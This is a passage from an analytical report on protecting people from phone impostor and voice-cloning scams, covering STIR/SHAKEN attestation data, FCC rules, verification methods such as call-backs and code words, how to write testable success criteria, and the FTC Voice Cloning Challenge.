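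It is also hard to tell how often level A is wrong, because the figures submitted to the FCC measure different things. Numeracle, a caller identity company, reported that 48 percent of illegal calls carry level A. But an illegal call isn't always spoofed. A robocaller who rents his own numbers can break the law even when every attestation on his calls is correct.

The American Bankers Association's evidence is more relevant because it covers only spoofed calls. The association analysed 12,900 calls that displayed numbers belonging to 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had received level A or B. But this figure combines the two levels. A company that attaches level B doesn't claim that its customer has a right to the number, so a spoofed call with level B isn't necessarily a false pass.

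The best evidence comes from Transaction Network Services (TNS), which analyses calls for phone companies. It looked at calls from invalid numbers, which nobody should be able to verify as theirs, so level A is almost certainly wrong on any of them. In the first half of 2025, some of the largest carriers attached level A to about 8 percent of their calls from invalid numbers, and smaller carriers attached it to 57 percent. These percentages cover only calls from invalid numbers, so a customer can't use them to work out how likely it is that a level-A call is spoofed.

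#### What the monthly figures show

TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, publishes statistics from hundreds of phone companies that use its products. According to its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), 54.8 percent of the calls these companies received that month arrived signed, the highest share the firm had seen. Level A accounted for 33.8 percent of calls, level B for 5.7 percent and level C for 8.0 percent. TransNexus doesn't explain why the three levels add up to 47.5 percent rather than 54.8 percent.

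Calls with higher levels do seem less likely to be robocalls. Robocalls made up 1.6 percent of calls with level A, 3.8 percent with level B and 7.8 percent with level C. But level A is far more common, so many robocalls still have it. Out of 100,000 calls, that works out to about 540 robocalls with level A, 220 with level B and 620 with level C, so nearly two in five signed robocalls have the highest level. The ten companies with the largest share of robocalls among their signed calls used level A for 71 percent of the calls they signed.

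This is a problem for anyone who wants to treat level A as a pass. The FCC has asked whether stricter standards would make level A trustworthy enough to prohibit companies from blocking level-A calls or labelling them as spam. Such a ban under the standards of August 2026 would have protected nearly 40 percent of signed robocalls. Some of those may have been harmless, since schools also use robocalls to announce closures.

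The share of calls with level A would be an even worse success criterion. It rose from 28.2 percent in November 2025, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025), to 33.8 percent nine months later. The rise could mean that more companies are checking their customers' numbers, or that more are attaching level A without checking. If a regulator set a target of 50 percent, companies would have more reason to skip the check.

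### Calls that arrive unsigned

Nearly half of the calls in TransNexus's August figures had no signature when they arrived. One major reason is that STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that use internet protocol, so a call can lose its signature when it crosses an older circuit. Eight respondents to the FCC's 2025 request for comments on the system mentioned this weakness, and five mentioned wrong level-A attestations, according to TransNexus's *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*.

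The problem is much smaller among the largest carriers. TNS (2025) found that 84 percent of calls between them were signed and verified in the first half of 2025. Only 17.5 percent of calls between smaller carriers were signed in 2025, according to BriefGlance's *Robocall Mitigation Gap Widens Between US Telecom Giants and Smaller Carriers*, a summary of a later TNS report. A national average would hide this difference, so a customer of a small rural company could get very little protection even when the average looked good.

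TransNexus suspects that some companies deliberately route calls over the older circuits to remove their own identity from the record. But a receiving company can't safely assume that an unsigned call is a scam, because it could also come from a hospital whose phone company hasn't modernised. In 2025 the FCC proposed to make companies either upgrade their older networks or adopt another way of authenticating calls on them (PolicyRisk, *FCC considers caller-ID authentication rules for companies on older networks*, 2025).

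Foreign calls are also hard to verify. When a call enters the country, the American company that receives it (the gateway) usually knows nothing about the caller and signs at level C. The signature can help investigators identify that company, but the person who answers may still see an American number. TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted FNPRM and Public Notice Proposing to Enhance Robocall Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary of proposals from October 2025, reports that the FCC asked for views on banning the spoofing of American numbers on foreign calls.

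A ban on spoofing wouldn't stop SIM boxes, which TNS (2026) gives as one reason to trust level A less. A SIM box holds many SIM cards and passes calls from elsewhere onto a local mobile network, so a call from another continent looks like a local one. The number on the screen belongs to one of the cards, so an attestation about the number could be correct even though the caller has nothing to do with the organisation he names.

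### What the FCC has changed

Several recent FCC rules concern which companies can sign calls or obtain numbers. Under rules that took effect on 18 September 2025, phone companies may hire another firm to sign calls, but they must choose the attestation level themselves and have the calls signed with their own certificate (FCC, 2025). Access to numbers also matters, because a criminal who can get his own number doesn't need to spoof someone else's. In December 2025, the FCC adopted a requirement for internet phone companies with direct access to numbers to certify that they comply with its robocall, public safety and national security rules (FCC, 2025). On 19 November 2026, it voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to American numbers, according to *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (Mack, 2026).

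The FCC can also cut a company off by removing it from the Robocall Mitigation Database. Phone companies may accept calls directly only from companies listed in this database, which has over 11,000 filings (FCC, *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database*, 2026). In November 2026 the agency removed eight companies that had ignored requests to trace suspicious calls, bringing the total removed since January 2025 to more than 1,400 (Keith, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*, 2026).

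This is a large number, but the FCC would need other evidence to show that fewer impostors are getting through. A company removed from the database can sometimes still sign calls because, as STI-GA's *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026) explains, it may have another filing under the name of an affiliate or owner. STI-GA's own review identified only 52 potential removals and led to a few actual ones.

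The most relevant of the other changes, which the FCC proposed in October 2025, would require the receiving company to send a verified caller name whenever it tells the phone that a number is unlikely to be spoofed. The test would then cover the organisation as well as the number, but it would still depend on level A. If a company verified the wrong customer, the name on the screen would make the impostor more convincing.

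The May 2026 proposal would write the three attestation levels into the FCC's own rules and specify what a company must do to satisfy them. In November 2026, the FCC also proposed wider use of robocall-blocking technology, according to *FCC Proposes Tougher Robocall Blocking* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). Neither proposal would establish who is speaking or whether the request is honest.

### Checks that people and apps can make

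#### Calling back on a known number

A customer who gets a call from someone claiming to work for her bank can hang up and dial the number printed on her card. Spoofing changes the number her phone displays, but it doesn't redirect the calls she makes. If the bank answers, she knows who she is talking to and can ask whether it really wanted her to move her money. Calling back is therefore one of the few checks that can test whether a request is honest, provided that the employee who answers is honest and can see the bank's records.

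An impostor can defeat a call-back check by giving the customer the number to call. On some landlines, he can also stay on the line after she hangs up, play a dial tone and pretend to answer as the bank. Calling from another phone avoids this, and also helps if a malicious app on her own phone is redirecting her calls.

But an impostor may not need any of these tricks if he can stop her from hanging up. A caller who says that her daughter has been arrested and has one minute to talk gives her a strong reason to stay on the line. If she does call her daughter and gets no answer, she may think the arrest is real.

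There is little evidence on how often people call back under this kind of pressure. Participants in Heiding and colleagues' survey had nobody to call back. A useful experiment would give people a working number and record how many dialled it before agreeing to pay.

#### Code words and private questions

In December 2024 the FBI advised families to agree on a secret word or phrase to verify each other's identity. A caller who gives the right word proves only that they know it. The family still has to assume that no outsider does, but an impostor could have found it in hacked messages or tricked a relative into revealing it.

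A stressed victim can also give the word away ("Is it pineapple?") or accept an excuse for not knowing it. A caller who claims to have a head injury has a plausible reason to forget the word, and a real granddaughter in an accident might forget it too.

A private question can expose an impostor without any preparation. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that an executive at Ferrari had received messages about a confidential acquisition that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. A caller then imitated Vigna's voice, including his southern Italian accent, and said he was using a different number because the matter was sensitive. The executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the voice and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the call ended abruptly.

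This was a good question because the answer was recent and the impostor was unlikely to have seen it. If the caller had known the title, the executive would have learned only that the caller was Vigna or someone with access to what Vigna had said. The executive was already suspicious, and someone convinced by the voice might never have thought to ask. Ferrari is a single case, and a company whose executive asked a worse question would have less reason to tell a reporter.

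A wrong answer can be much stronger evidence than a right one. Suppose that a group of families gets 200 emergency calls asking for money, and 20 are genuine. If 90 percent of the real relatives remember the code word and 5 percent of the impostors have learned it, 18 relatives and 9 impostors will pass. A third of the callers who pass are impostors, even though the code word stops 95 percent of impostors. Among the 173 callers who fail, only two are real relatives. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a family should stop if the caller gets the word wrong and keep checking even if the caller gets it right.

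#### Confirmation in a bank's app

Some banks let customers check in the bank's app whether the bank is on the phone with them. Monzo, a British bank, has offered this since 2023. The app gets its information from the bank's own systems, so a spoofed number or a cloned voice has no effect on it. If the app correctly shows a live call from the bank, the customer knows the bank is calling her, but not whether the employee is honest.

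A criminal could ring the bank posing as the customer while also ringing the customer posing as the bank. If the bank's app displayed any open call on the customer's account, it might then confirm the impostor's story. Displaying only calls placed by the bank would make this deception harder.

A customer who sees that the bank isn't calling has a good reason to hang up. The impostor's best response is to explain the result away, for example by saying that the fraud department uses a separate system or that hackers have taken over the app. The bank should measure how many customers open the app during a suspicious call and what they do next. The South Korean experiment with warnings measured suspicion but not whether anyone hung up, so it doesn't show that customers will act on the result. An app like this also doesn't protect people from callers who impersonate relatives, such as a scammer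 whom a mother mistakes for her daughter.

#### Software that listens for synthetic speech

A detector analyses the sound of the voice and estimates whether a machine produced it. It does not identify the caller, so even a perfect detector could not confirm any of the five identity claims. An alert would still be strong evidence against a caller who claimed to be someone's daughter speaking live.

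*Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (Müller et al., 2022) reports that detectors did much worse on internet recordings of politicians and celebrities than on a standard laboratory dataset. Detectors have improved since then, but so have cloned voices. A phone line also adds compression and noise, which makes detection harder, and an impostor can try several voice models until one fools the detector.

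Most calls don't use a cloned voice, so even a detector with a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false warnings. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 calls use a cloned voice, and that a detector catches 95 percent of them while wrongly flagging 2 percent of the rest. It will flag 95 cloned voices and 1,998 human ones, so fewer than one warning in twenty will be correct. Customers would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Engineers testing a detector should therefore report both the share of cloned voices it catches and the share of its warnings that are correct on a realistic mix of calls.

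#### What each method can establish

The matrix below assumes that the caller has passed the check used by each method. "Bypassed" means that the method doesn't rely on the incoming number. A bank could combine several methods, but combining two that test only the number adds little if both rely on the same mistaken attestation. Calling back before sending money is the most useful addition, because it can test both the organisation and its request.

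| Method | Number not falsified | Right to use the number | Named organisation is calling | Named person is speaking | Request is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STIR/SHAKEN, level A | Yes, if the signing company checked | Yes, if the signing company checked | No | No | No |
| Verified caller name (FCC proposal) | Relies on the attestation | Relies on the attestation | Yes, if someone checked the name properly | No | No |
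| Calling back on a known number | Bypassed | Bypassed | Confirms who answers, and they can say whether they called | Only if that person answers and the customer can recognise them | Partly, if the organisation or person confirms the request |
| Code word or private question | Bypassed | Bypassed | No | Partly, if nobody else knows the answer | No |
| Live-call confirmation in a bank's app | Bypassed | Bypassed | Yes, if the app shows only calls placed by the bank | No | No |
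| Synthetic-voice detection | No | No | No | No, because a human impostor also passes | No |

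## What must a criterion state before a stranger can apply it?

Suppose a bank's head of fraud writes down the goal "people can verify who is calling" and hires an auditor to check a year later whether the bank has met it. The auditor doesn't know whether "people" means the bank's customers or everyone in the country, or whether hanging up on every caller counts as verifying who is calling. She could ask the head of fraud, but then the verdict would depend on his answer.

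Forecasting platforms have years of practice writing criteria for strangers to apply. People use these websites to bet on future events or estimate their probabilities, and somebody later decides what happened by applying a text called the resolution criteria. Metaculus, one of the platforms, compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers reach different but reasonable interpretations, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own.

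Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include the Clairvoyance Test, which comes from the political scientist Philip Tetlock. The writer imagines handing the question to someone who can see the future and asks whether that person could give a definite answer. "Will the US decline as a world power?" does badly on this test, and so does "people can verify who is calling". But a question can pass the test and still be useless to an auditor, because a clairvoyant would know things the auditor wouldn't, such as whether a customer briefly believed the caller before hanging up.

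### Nine things to state

| Part | What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Whose protection the test measures | The bank tests its own staff and reports the result for all its customers |
| Situation | What kind of call, at what time, with what request | Testers ring people who are sitting quietly and waiting for the call |
| Adversary and effort | What the impostor knows, which tools he has, how often he may try | A stranger reading a script in his own voice counts as an attack |
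| Evidence | Which records the grader examines | One grader uses complaints, another uses bank records, and they disagree |
| Threshold | How many failures are too many, and out of how many trials | The bank calls 80 percent a success and its customers call it a failure |
| Time window | When the calls take place, and how late evidence may arrive | A payment made in December and discovered in January counts for one grader only |
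| Unclear cases | What happens to lost recordings and odd events | The grader drops them, and some of the failures disappear |
| Grader | Who decides, and what they stand to gain | The company that sells the detector judges its own product |
| Revision | Who may change the wording, and until when | The bank relaxes the threshold after seeing the results |

A criterion can easily omit the adversary's effort, such as how many times an impostor calls each customer. If customers accept 2 percent of impostor calls and each call is an independent attempt, an impostor who calls the same customer ten times has an 18 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18). A limit per call is therefore much weaker than the same limit per customer.

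### How criteria fail in practice

Polymarket, a site for betting on future events, had a market on whether the company Strategy would sell any of its bitcoin by the end of 31 May 2026, and traders exchanged more than $60 million in it. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but didn't disclose the sale until 1 June, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026). Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) reports that somebody had already proposed "No" as the outcome by then.

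Under the original rule, the answer was "Yes" if Strategy "sells any of its Bitcoin" by the deadline, and Galaxy (2026) points out that nothing required the company to announce the sale by then. But according to The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), Polymarket held that confirmation after the deadline didn't count. Traders challenged "No" twice, but the final answer was still "No", so people who had correctly predicted the sale lost their money.

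The traders who bet on "Yes" seem to have read the rule correctly. Polymarket had a practical reason for its view, though, because it can't keep a market open forever in case a late filing turns up. The question would have passed the Clairvoyance Test, because anyone who could see the future would have seen the sale. But the rule had one date where it needed at least two, a deadline for the sale and a deadline for evidence of it. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices, makes a similar distinction. It dates each event by the first web report that satisfied the market's rule, because the official verdict comes after a delay that depends on the dispute process.

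Other disputes have been about what ordinary words mean. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a market that stalled over whether an interim agreement could count as "permanent". In another market, worth over $200 million, traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and they argued about whether a suit needs a tie or a matching jacket and trousers. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* discusses a smaller bet, made in 2016, about restaurants selling cultured meat. Five years later, the bettors needed an arbiter to settle what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant.

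#### Who decides, and who may change the rule

When Polymarket traders dispute an outcome, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on it, and people with more tokens get more votes. A Wall Street Journal analysis, in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, found that in nearly one in five disputes over the past year, at least one voter stood to gain or lose money on the result. In most disputes, the ten largest holders had more than half the votes. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation.

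The voters' incentives are a problem even if all of them are honest. UMA fines people who vote with the minority, which it says pushes voters towards the correct answer. But the fine depends on how other people vote, so a voter who thinks most of them are wrong still has a financial incentive to vote with them.

Metaculus lets only its own staff resolve ordinary questions, and it strongly discourages changes to a question once people can forecast on it. The staff can still clarify an open question if it is new or contradicts itself. For some very important questions, they appoint a named person or group to give the verdict. Metaculus labels a question it can't settle "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, and "annulled" if the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them. An auditor could use the same distinction to decide whether to collect better evidence, as when a recording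 is lost, or to revise the criterion before the next test, as when a call doesn't fit any case its writers foresaw.

#### Does careful wording help?

There is some evidence that clear wording helps less than one might expect. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave four language models the rules of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed Polymarket markets and asked which would lead to a dispute. The best model was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that clear wording is not decisive, and that disputes arise mainly from conflicting reports, missing evidence and late confirmation.

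Another explanation is that these models are bad at spotting gaps in a rule. A gap also causes a dispute only if a case arises that the rule doesn't cover. If Strategy had sold its bitcoin on 10 May and filed the report on the 15th, nobody would have noticed that the rule lacked a date for evidence. Writers should probably spend less time polishing sentences and more time imagining awkward cases.

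### What makes a question hard for a language model to resolve

Researchers have started using language models as the outside judge. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions and resolve them a few months later by searching the web. A human expert checked 100 of the verdicts and found four errors. Two were wrong answers, and two were "yes" or "no" answers to questions that the agents should have annulled.

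The expert thought that three of the 100 questions needed annulling because the necessary data didn't exist. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one, and the allowed sources for the other two had never published the figures. None of the three had a vague threshold or an undefined word. Metaculus advises question writers to name a fallback in case a source disappears, and a scam criterion that relies on a bank's annual fraud report needs one for the same reason.

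The agents also had trouble establishing that something had *not* happened. If the United States had attacked Greenland, we would have heard about it, so a lack of news is good evidence that it didn't. But when a question asked whether the US Treasury had added at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, some agents found no news about it and wrongly took that to mean it had not. The criterion "No customer was deceived by a cloned voice this year" has the same problem, because no search could rule out a victim who never came forward. A staged test avoids this problem because the testers know about every call.

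Some subjects are much harder to judge than others. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three language models the same evidence on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, another betting site. The models' combined vote matched Kalshi's verdict on 93 percent of sports questions but only 58 percent of questions about companies. When the models read one another's reasoning before a final vote, their overall accuracy fell from about 83 to 76 percent, apparently because some dropped correct answers after reading confident arguments for wrong ones. It therefore seems wise to have graders decide separately.

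Kota also tested a rule for unclear cases, under which a human would judge any question unless all three models agreed and were highly confident. Only 47 percent of the questions met that condition, and the models were right on 97.9 percent of those. Wen and colleagues found that the best model matched the UMA vote in 89.6 percent of 259 disputed markets. That figure measures agreement with the voters, who may be wrong. For example, a model that correctly concluded that Strategy had sold its bitcoin would have been scored as wrong.

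### From a slogan to a test

The head of fraud's goal needs several rewrites before the auditor can use it. His first draft is the slogan:

> Draft 1: People can verify who is calling.

"Verify" could refer to the number, the organisation, the person or the request, and a customer might verify a caller correctly and still send the money. The second draft replaces it with something that customers do:

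> Draft 2: When an impostor phones one of the bank's customers, the customer doesn't give him money or a passcode.

This removes the ambiguity about what customers have to achieve. But it doesn't specify what kind of impostor they face, and one failure among millions of calls would be enough to break it. The third draft fixes the attack and the number of failures allowed:

> Draft 3: When a tester calls the bank's customers and poses as a relative, using the relative's cloned voice and phone number, customers accept at most 2 percent of the calls.

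The auditor now knows what to test, but she still doesn't know how many calls to make, whether "I'll send it" counts as accepting, or what to do about customers who reject every caller. The number of calls can be calculated.

### How many calls are enough?

If the testers make 20 calls and every customer refuses, the result could easily be luck. A bank whose customers accept 5 percent of such calls would still have a 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, chance of all 20 being refused.

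The usual approach is to ask how likely a perfect score would be if the true rate were exactly at the limit. At a true rate of 2 percent, each customer refuses with probability 0.98, and *n* independent customers all refuse with probability 0.98^*n*. The auditor wants this to be at most 5 percent, which is what "95 percent confidence" means here:

0.98^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

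She therefore needs 149 calls with no acceptances, since 0.98^149 is just under 0.05. As a quick rule, the true failure rate after *n* trials with no failures is probably below 3/*n*, which gives 150 calls for a limit of 2 percent. She would need about 300 calls for the head of fraud's original target of one in a hundred.

A perfect score is a harsh requirement, though. If customers accept only 0.5 percent of impostor calls, the bank is doing four times better than it has to, yet it would still fail a 149-call test more than half the time because of one unlucky customer. The auditor can allow a failure or two if she makes more calls:

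| Acceptances allowed | Calls needed to support "at most 2 percent" | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 47% |
| 1 | 236 | 67% |
| 2 | 313 | 79% |

She has to choose a row before the first call. If she starts with 149 calls, sees one acceptance and then continues to 236, she gives the bank a second chance to pass that the calculation doesn't allow for.

The calculation also assumes that the calls are independent. Ten calls to each of 15 households would provide much less evidence than one call to each of 150 households, because a family with a good code word might refuse all ten. The result applies only to the kind of call the testers made.

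### Genuine callers need a limit too

If all the bank's customers hung up on every caller, they would never accept an impostor's call, and the bank would pass draft 3 with a perfect score. But a customer's real daughter could not get help by phone. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* calls this kind of failure "trivial pathways". To prevent it, the criterion needs a separate limit on how often people, or the software that warns them, reject genuine callers.

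How strict this limit should be depends on how rare scams are. The share of a detector's alarms that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of calls that are scams, *d* is the share of scams that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of genuine calls that it wrongly flags. With the numbers from the earlier detector example (one scam per 1,000 calls, 95 percent detection and 2 percent false alarms), this is about 4.5 percent. Better detection would hardly help. Even if the detector caught every scam, the share would rise only to 4.8 percent. Reducing false alarms makes a much bigger difference:

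| Genuine calls wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that are real | Genuine calls needed to support the limit, with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.5% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 16% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 49% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 90% | about 30,000 |

To make about half of the alarms real, the bank would have to show that its detector wrongly flags no more than one genuine call in a thousand, which takes about twenty times as many test calls as the limit on impostors. A software company can do this by playing recordings to its detector. Staging 3,000 calls to real families would be much harder, but families don't need such a strict limit because they judge only the rare calls in which a relative urgently asks for money, and a larger share of those may be scams. The final draft lets customers turn away at most 5 percent of genuine callers. By the same arithmetic as before, 124 calls with no more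 than two mistakes are enough to support this limit.

### The fourth draft

> Draft 4: The bank meets the criterion if customers accept no more than two of 313 impostor calls and turn away no more than two of 124 genuine callers, under these conditions:
>
> - Population: adult customers, chosen at random from those who agreed at least three months earlier to receive a test call. Each household gets one call.
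> - Situation: the call comes at an unannounced time between 1 March and 30 November 2027 and includes an urgent request for $500 or a passcode. Genuine callers are real relatives who make the same request, half of them from an unfamiliar phone.
> - Adversary: a tester who has a voice clone made from one minute of the relative's speech, displays the relative's number, and has spent an hour reading about the family online.
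> - Accepted: within 24 hours, the customer tries to send the money or reveals the passcode.
> - Turned away: the customer says she doesn't believe the caller, or hangs up without answering the request, and doesn't confirm within an hour that the caller was the relative.
> - Evidence: recordings, phone records and the log of a test account that receives the payments, all collected by 31 December 2027. If a recording is missing, the graders use the other records where they can.
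> - Unclear cases: if the graders can't classify a call from the records, or the customer says during the call that it must be a test, the testers call another household. They publish the number of replacements. If they replace more than 5 percent of the calls in either group, the test has no result.
> - Graders: two auditors with no financial interest in the result, who judge each call separately. A third settles disagreements.
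> - Revision: the bank and the auditors can change the wording together until the first call. Later changes apply only to the next test.

This removes the remaining ambiguities about the number of calls, the meaning of "accepted" and the treatment of customers who trust nobody, but it makes the criterion much longer. Longer criteria take more work to write and apply. Metaculus rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. A contributor to *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a LessWrong forum discussion, argues that many people wouldn't bother to write questions if they had to be as precise as Metaculus requires. The effort is easier to justify for a bank with thousands of customers at risk.

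The test still has weaknesses that more precise wording can't remove. Volunteers may be more careful than other customers, and agreeing to a test call puts them on guard, even three months later. The bank should also be careful how it announces a pass. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* has moderators check that a question's headline doesn't claim more or less than its criteria. "Our customers can verify who is calling" would claim too much, but the bank could accurately say "Volunteers refused at least 98 percent of calls from a cloned relative" if it also gave the level of confidence.

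### Five borderline calls

A good way to check the draft criterion is to give the auditors some calls that are hard to classify and see whether they reach the same verdict without asking the head of fraud.

1. A real daughter rings from a borrowed phone. Her mother doesn't believe her, hangs up and rings the daughter's own number, but nobody answers. If an hour passes and she still hasn't confirmed who called, she has turned away a genuine caller, even though she followed the standard advice. If she had asked a private question and accepted the right answer, the call would have been a success.

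2. A father tells the impostor "I'll send it now", then hangs up, rings his son and keeps his money. He hasn't accepted the call, because he never tried to pay. Under draft 3, one auditor might have counted his promise and another might not.

3. A customer tries to send $500, but the bank's software blocks the payment. She has accepted the call. The head of fraud may object that she lost nothing, but the test measures whether customers can recognise an impostor, and he needs a separate criterion for whether the bank can stop the payment.

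4. A grandmother asks "Is it pineapple?", which is the family's code word, and then becomes suspicious and refuses to pay. She hasn't accepted the call, since she gave away neither money nor the passcode. But a real impostor could ring again the next day and use the word. The draft allows only one call per household, so the test can't show how much damage her mistake would do.

5. A customer laughs and says, "This is the bank's test, isn't it?" The testers replace the call. She might have caught a real impostor too, but she might also have been suspicious only because she had signed up for a test. If more than 5 percent of the impostor calls need replacing for reasons like this, the bank can't claim a pass, however few customers gave away their money.

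## How have public bodies turned scam protection into criteria?

Draft 4 of the bank's criterion needs 437 staged calls, and the result would cover only one bank. Governments want criteria for whole industries, so they usually check things that companies already record or can put in writing. In the United States, the FTC held a contest in 2024 for ideas to stop harmful voice cloning and judged the written entries. Singapore checks whether banks and phone companies carried out specific duties, and Australia has passed a law with broader ones. The United Kingdom makes banks refund customers whom criminals trick into sending money, and its regulator has paid for a study of whether fraud fell as a result.

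These governments are testing different things, and people can keep falling for scams even when the results look good:

| What the public body checks | Example | Main evidence | How the result can look good while scams continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promise | The FTC's contest | Written explanations | The product never reaches people's phones |
| A procedure | Singapore's duties | Company logs | Scammers use a method that the duties don't cover |
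| Compensation | UK refunds | Payments to victims | Banks refund more victims every year |
| Prevention | The UK study of fraud losses | Dated records of fraudulent payments | Criminals switch to payments that the study leaves out |

### The FTC's Voice Cloning Challenge

The FTC accepted entries to its Voice Cloning Challenge from 2 to 12 January 2024 and announced four winners that April. The official rules required each entry to address at least one of three "intervention points": limiting the unauthorised use of voice-cloning software, detecting cloned voices in real time, and checking afterwards whether a recording contained a cloned voice. Three judges from outside the agency scored the finalists out of 100. The rules excluded anyone with a family, business or financial tie to a judge.

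Some of the judges' questions had answers that an outsider could have found in the documents, while others needed a test or a forecast:

| Category | Points | An outsider could answer | Needs a test or a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well it works and how feasible it is | 50 | Does it require changes to phone networks? Which kinds of phone does it work on? | How well does it stop harm from cloned voices? |
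| Whether companies carry the burden instead of consumers | 20 | Who has to introduce it? What does the consumer have to do? | Can people without technical skills use it easily? |
| Resilience | 30 | Is there a plan for updating it? | How easily could criminals get round it? |

To win a prize, an entry had to score above zero in every category, which was a very low minimum. An entry with 1 point out of 50 in the first category and full marks in the others would have scored 51, beating an entry with 40, 5 and 5. The first category also combined effectiveness with feasibility, so a score of 25 could have meant that an idea worked well but was hard to introduce, or the reverse. Separate scores with a higher minimum for effectiveness would have been easier to interpret.

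The bigger problem was the evidence used to judge entries. An FTC panel chose up to 20 finalists from one-page abstracts and optional videos of up to five minutes, and the judges then read explanations of up to ten pages. The FTC asked for any test results, but entrants didn't need to have run a test, and their ideas could be purely conceptual. Entries also couldn't require the judges to create an account or spend money, so some products would have been hard to try. There was no common test set, so if two companies had each claimed 95 percent accuracy on recordings they chose themselves, the judges couldn't have compared them directly.

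The FTC warned entrants that the real test of a system is whether "bad actors" can break it. This is good advice, but nobody can run that test on a ten-page explanation. The public could see even less, because entrants could mark their explanations as confidential. The FTC's results page links to the winners' abstracts and videos but gives no scores.

Judging on paper has a reasonable defence. A set of human and cloned recordings would fairly test two detectors, but it would be useless for testing a tool that protects recordings before anyone clones them, or a microphone that doesn't exist yet. The FTC called the contest exploratory, and its $35,000 in prize money attracted ideas of all these kinds. On the day it announced the winners, the FTC acknowledged that there was "still no silver bullet" and that more testing was needed.

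The FTC could still have tested the detectors separately. NPR, the American public radio network, had recently tried several and judged only Pindrop's effective, according to Biometric Update's *Pindrop, Veridas raise biometric defenses against voice fraud*. The FTC, as a federal agency, could have run a larger comparison.

#### What became of the winners

AI Detect and Pindrop both check audio for signs of synthetic speech. OmniSpeech, the small company that makes AI Detect, released it for Zoom video meetings in early 2026. The software marks a voice green if it is probably human, red if it is a deepfake and yellow if the result is uncertain. *OmniSpeech Launches Real-Time Voice Deepfake Detection* (2026), published by the University of Maryland, where the company's founder works, mentions plans for a version for Zoom's phone service.

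Pindrop was already selling its technology to businesses when it entered the contest, and as a large organisation it could win recognition but no money. According to the FTC's announcement, Pindrop's software checks each call in two-second pieces. Biometric Update's *Zoom expands Pindrop deepfake detection to customer service* reports that Zoom added more of Pindrop's tools to its customer-service product in March 2026. These tools help businesses such as banks when impostors call their staff, but they don't help people who get such calls at home.

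DeFake, from a researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, would add inaudible distortions to recordings of a person's voice that make it harder to clone. Researchers are still studying this kind of protection, and it isn't clear how long any version of it will last. *De-AntiFake* (2025) tested several such tools and found that fewer than 20 percent of clones made from protected speech passed as the real speaker. Cleaning the recordings first raised this to 76.2 percent, on one measure, for a tool called AntiFake. *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) then described a new distortion that kept the rejection rate for clones above 90 percent even after standard cleaning. When the FTC's judges awarded points for resilience in 2024, they had to guess how well such protections would withstand attempts to remove them.

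OriginStory proposed to show that a voice came from a human body by measuring signals from the throat and mouth as the person speaks. Its entry relied on ready-made sensors already in many devices. But *Proving what's authentic for the human ear*, a spring 2026 RedTech article by OriginStory's chief executive and a co-author, describes hardware still in development, with a radar sensor next to the microphone, that could "eventually" go into phones. The idea therefore seems further from use in ordinary phones than the entry implied. Even a finished version would accept a human impostor's voice, as a detector would.

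Two years after the contest, two of the four winners had products for meetings or business calls. That is a decent record for a small prize fund, and the contest may have helped OmniSpeech find customers. But the prizes show only that three well-informed people found the proposals convincing, not that the proposals protect anyone from scams. The FTC could have learned more by holding back half the money until each winner had a working version that outsiders could test.

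### Duties that an auditor can check

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on 16 December 2024. When a customer activates a digital security token (the part of a banking app that approves payments), the bank must block high-risk actions, such as adding a new payee, for 12 hours. It must also send an alert as soon as money leaves the account, and give customers a way to report fraud and freeze the account at any hour. Phone companies must block text messages that show an organisation's name as the sender unless the messages come through an authorised distributor. They must also filter out messages containing known malicious links.

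These duties determine who pays when a customer loses money in a scam that the framework covers. If the bank breached a duty, it bears the loss. If the bank complied but the phone company didn't, the phone company pays. If both complied, the customer gets nothing under the framework.

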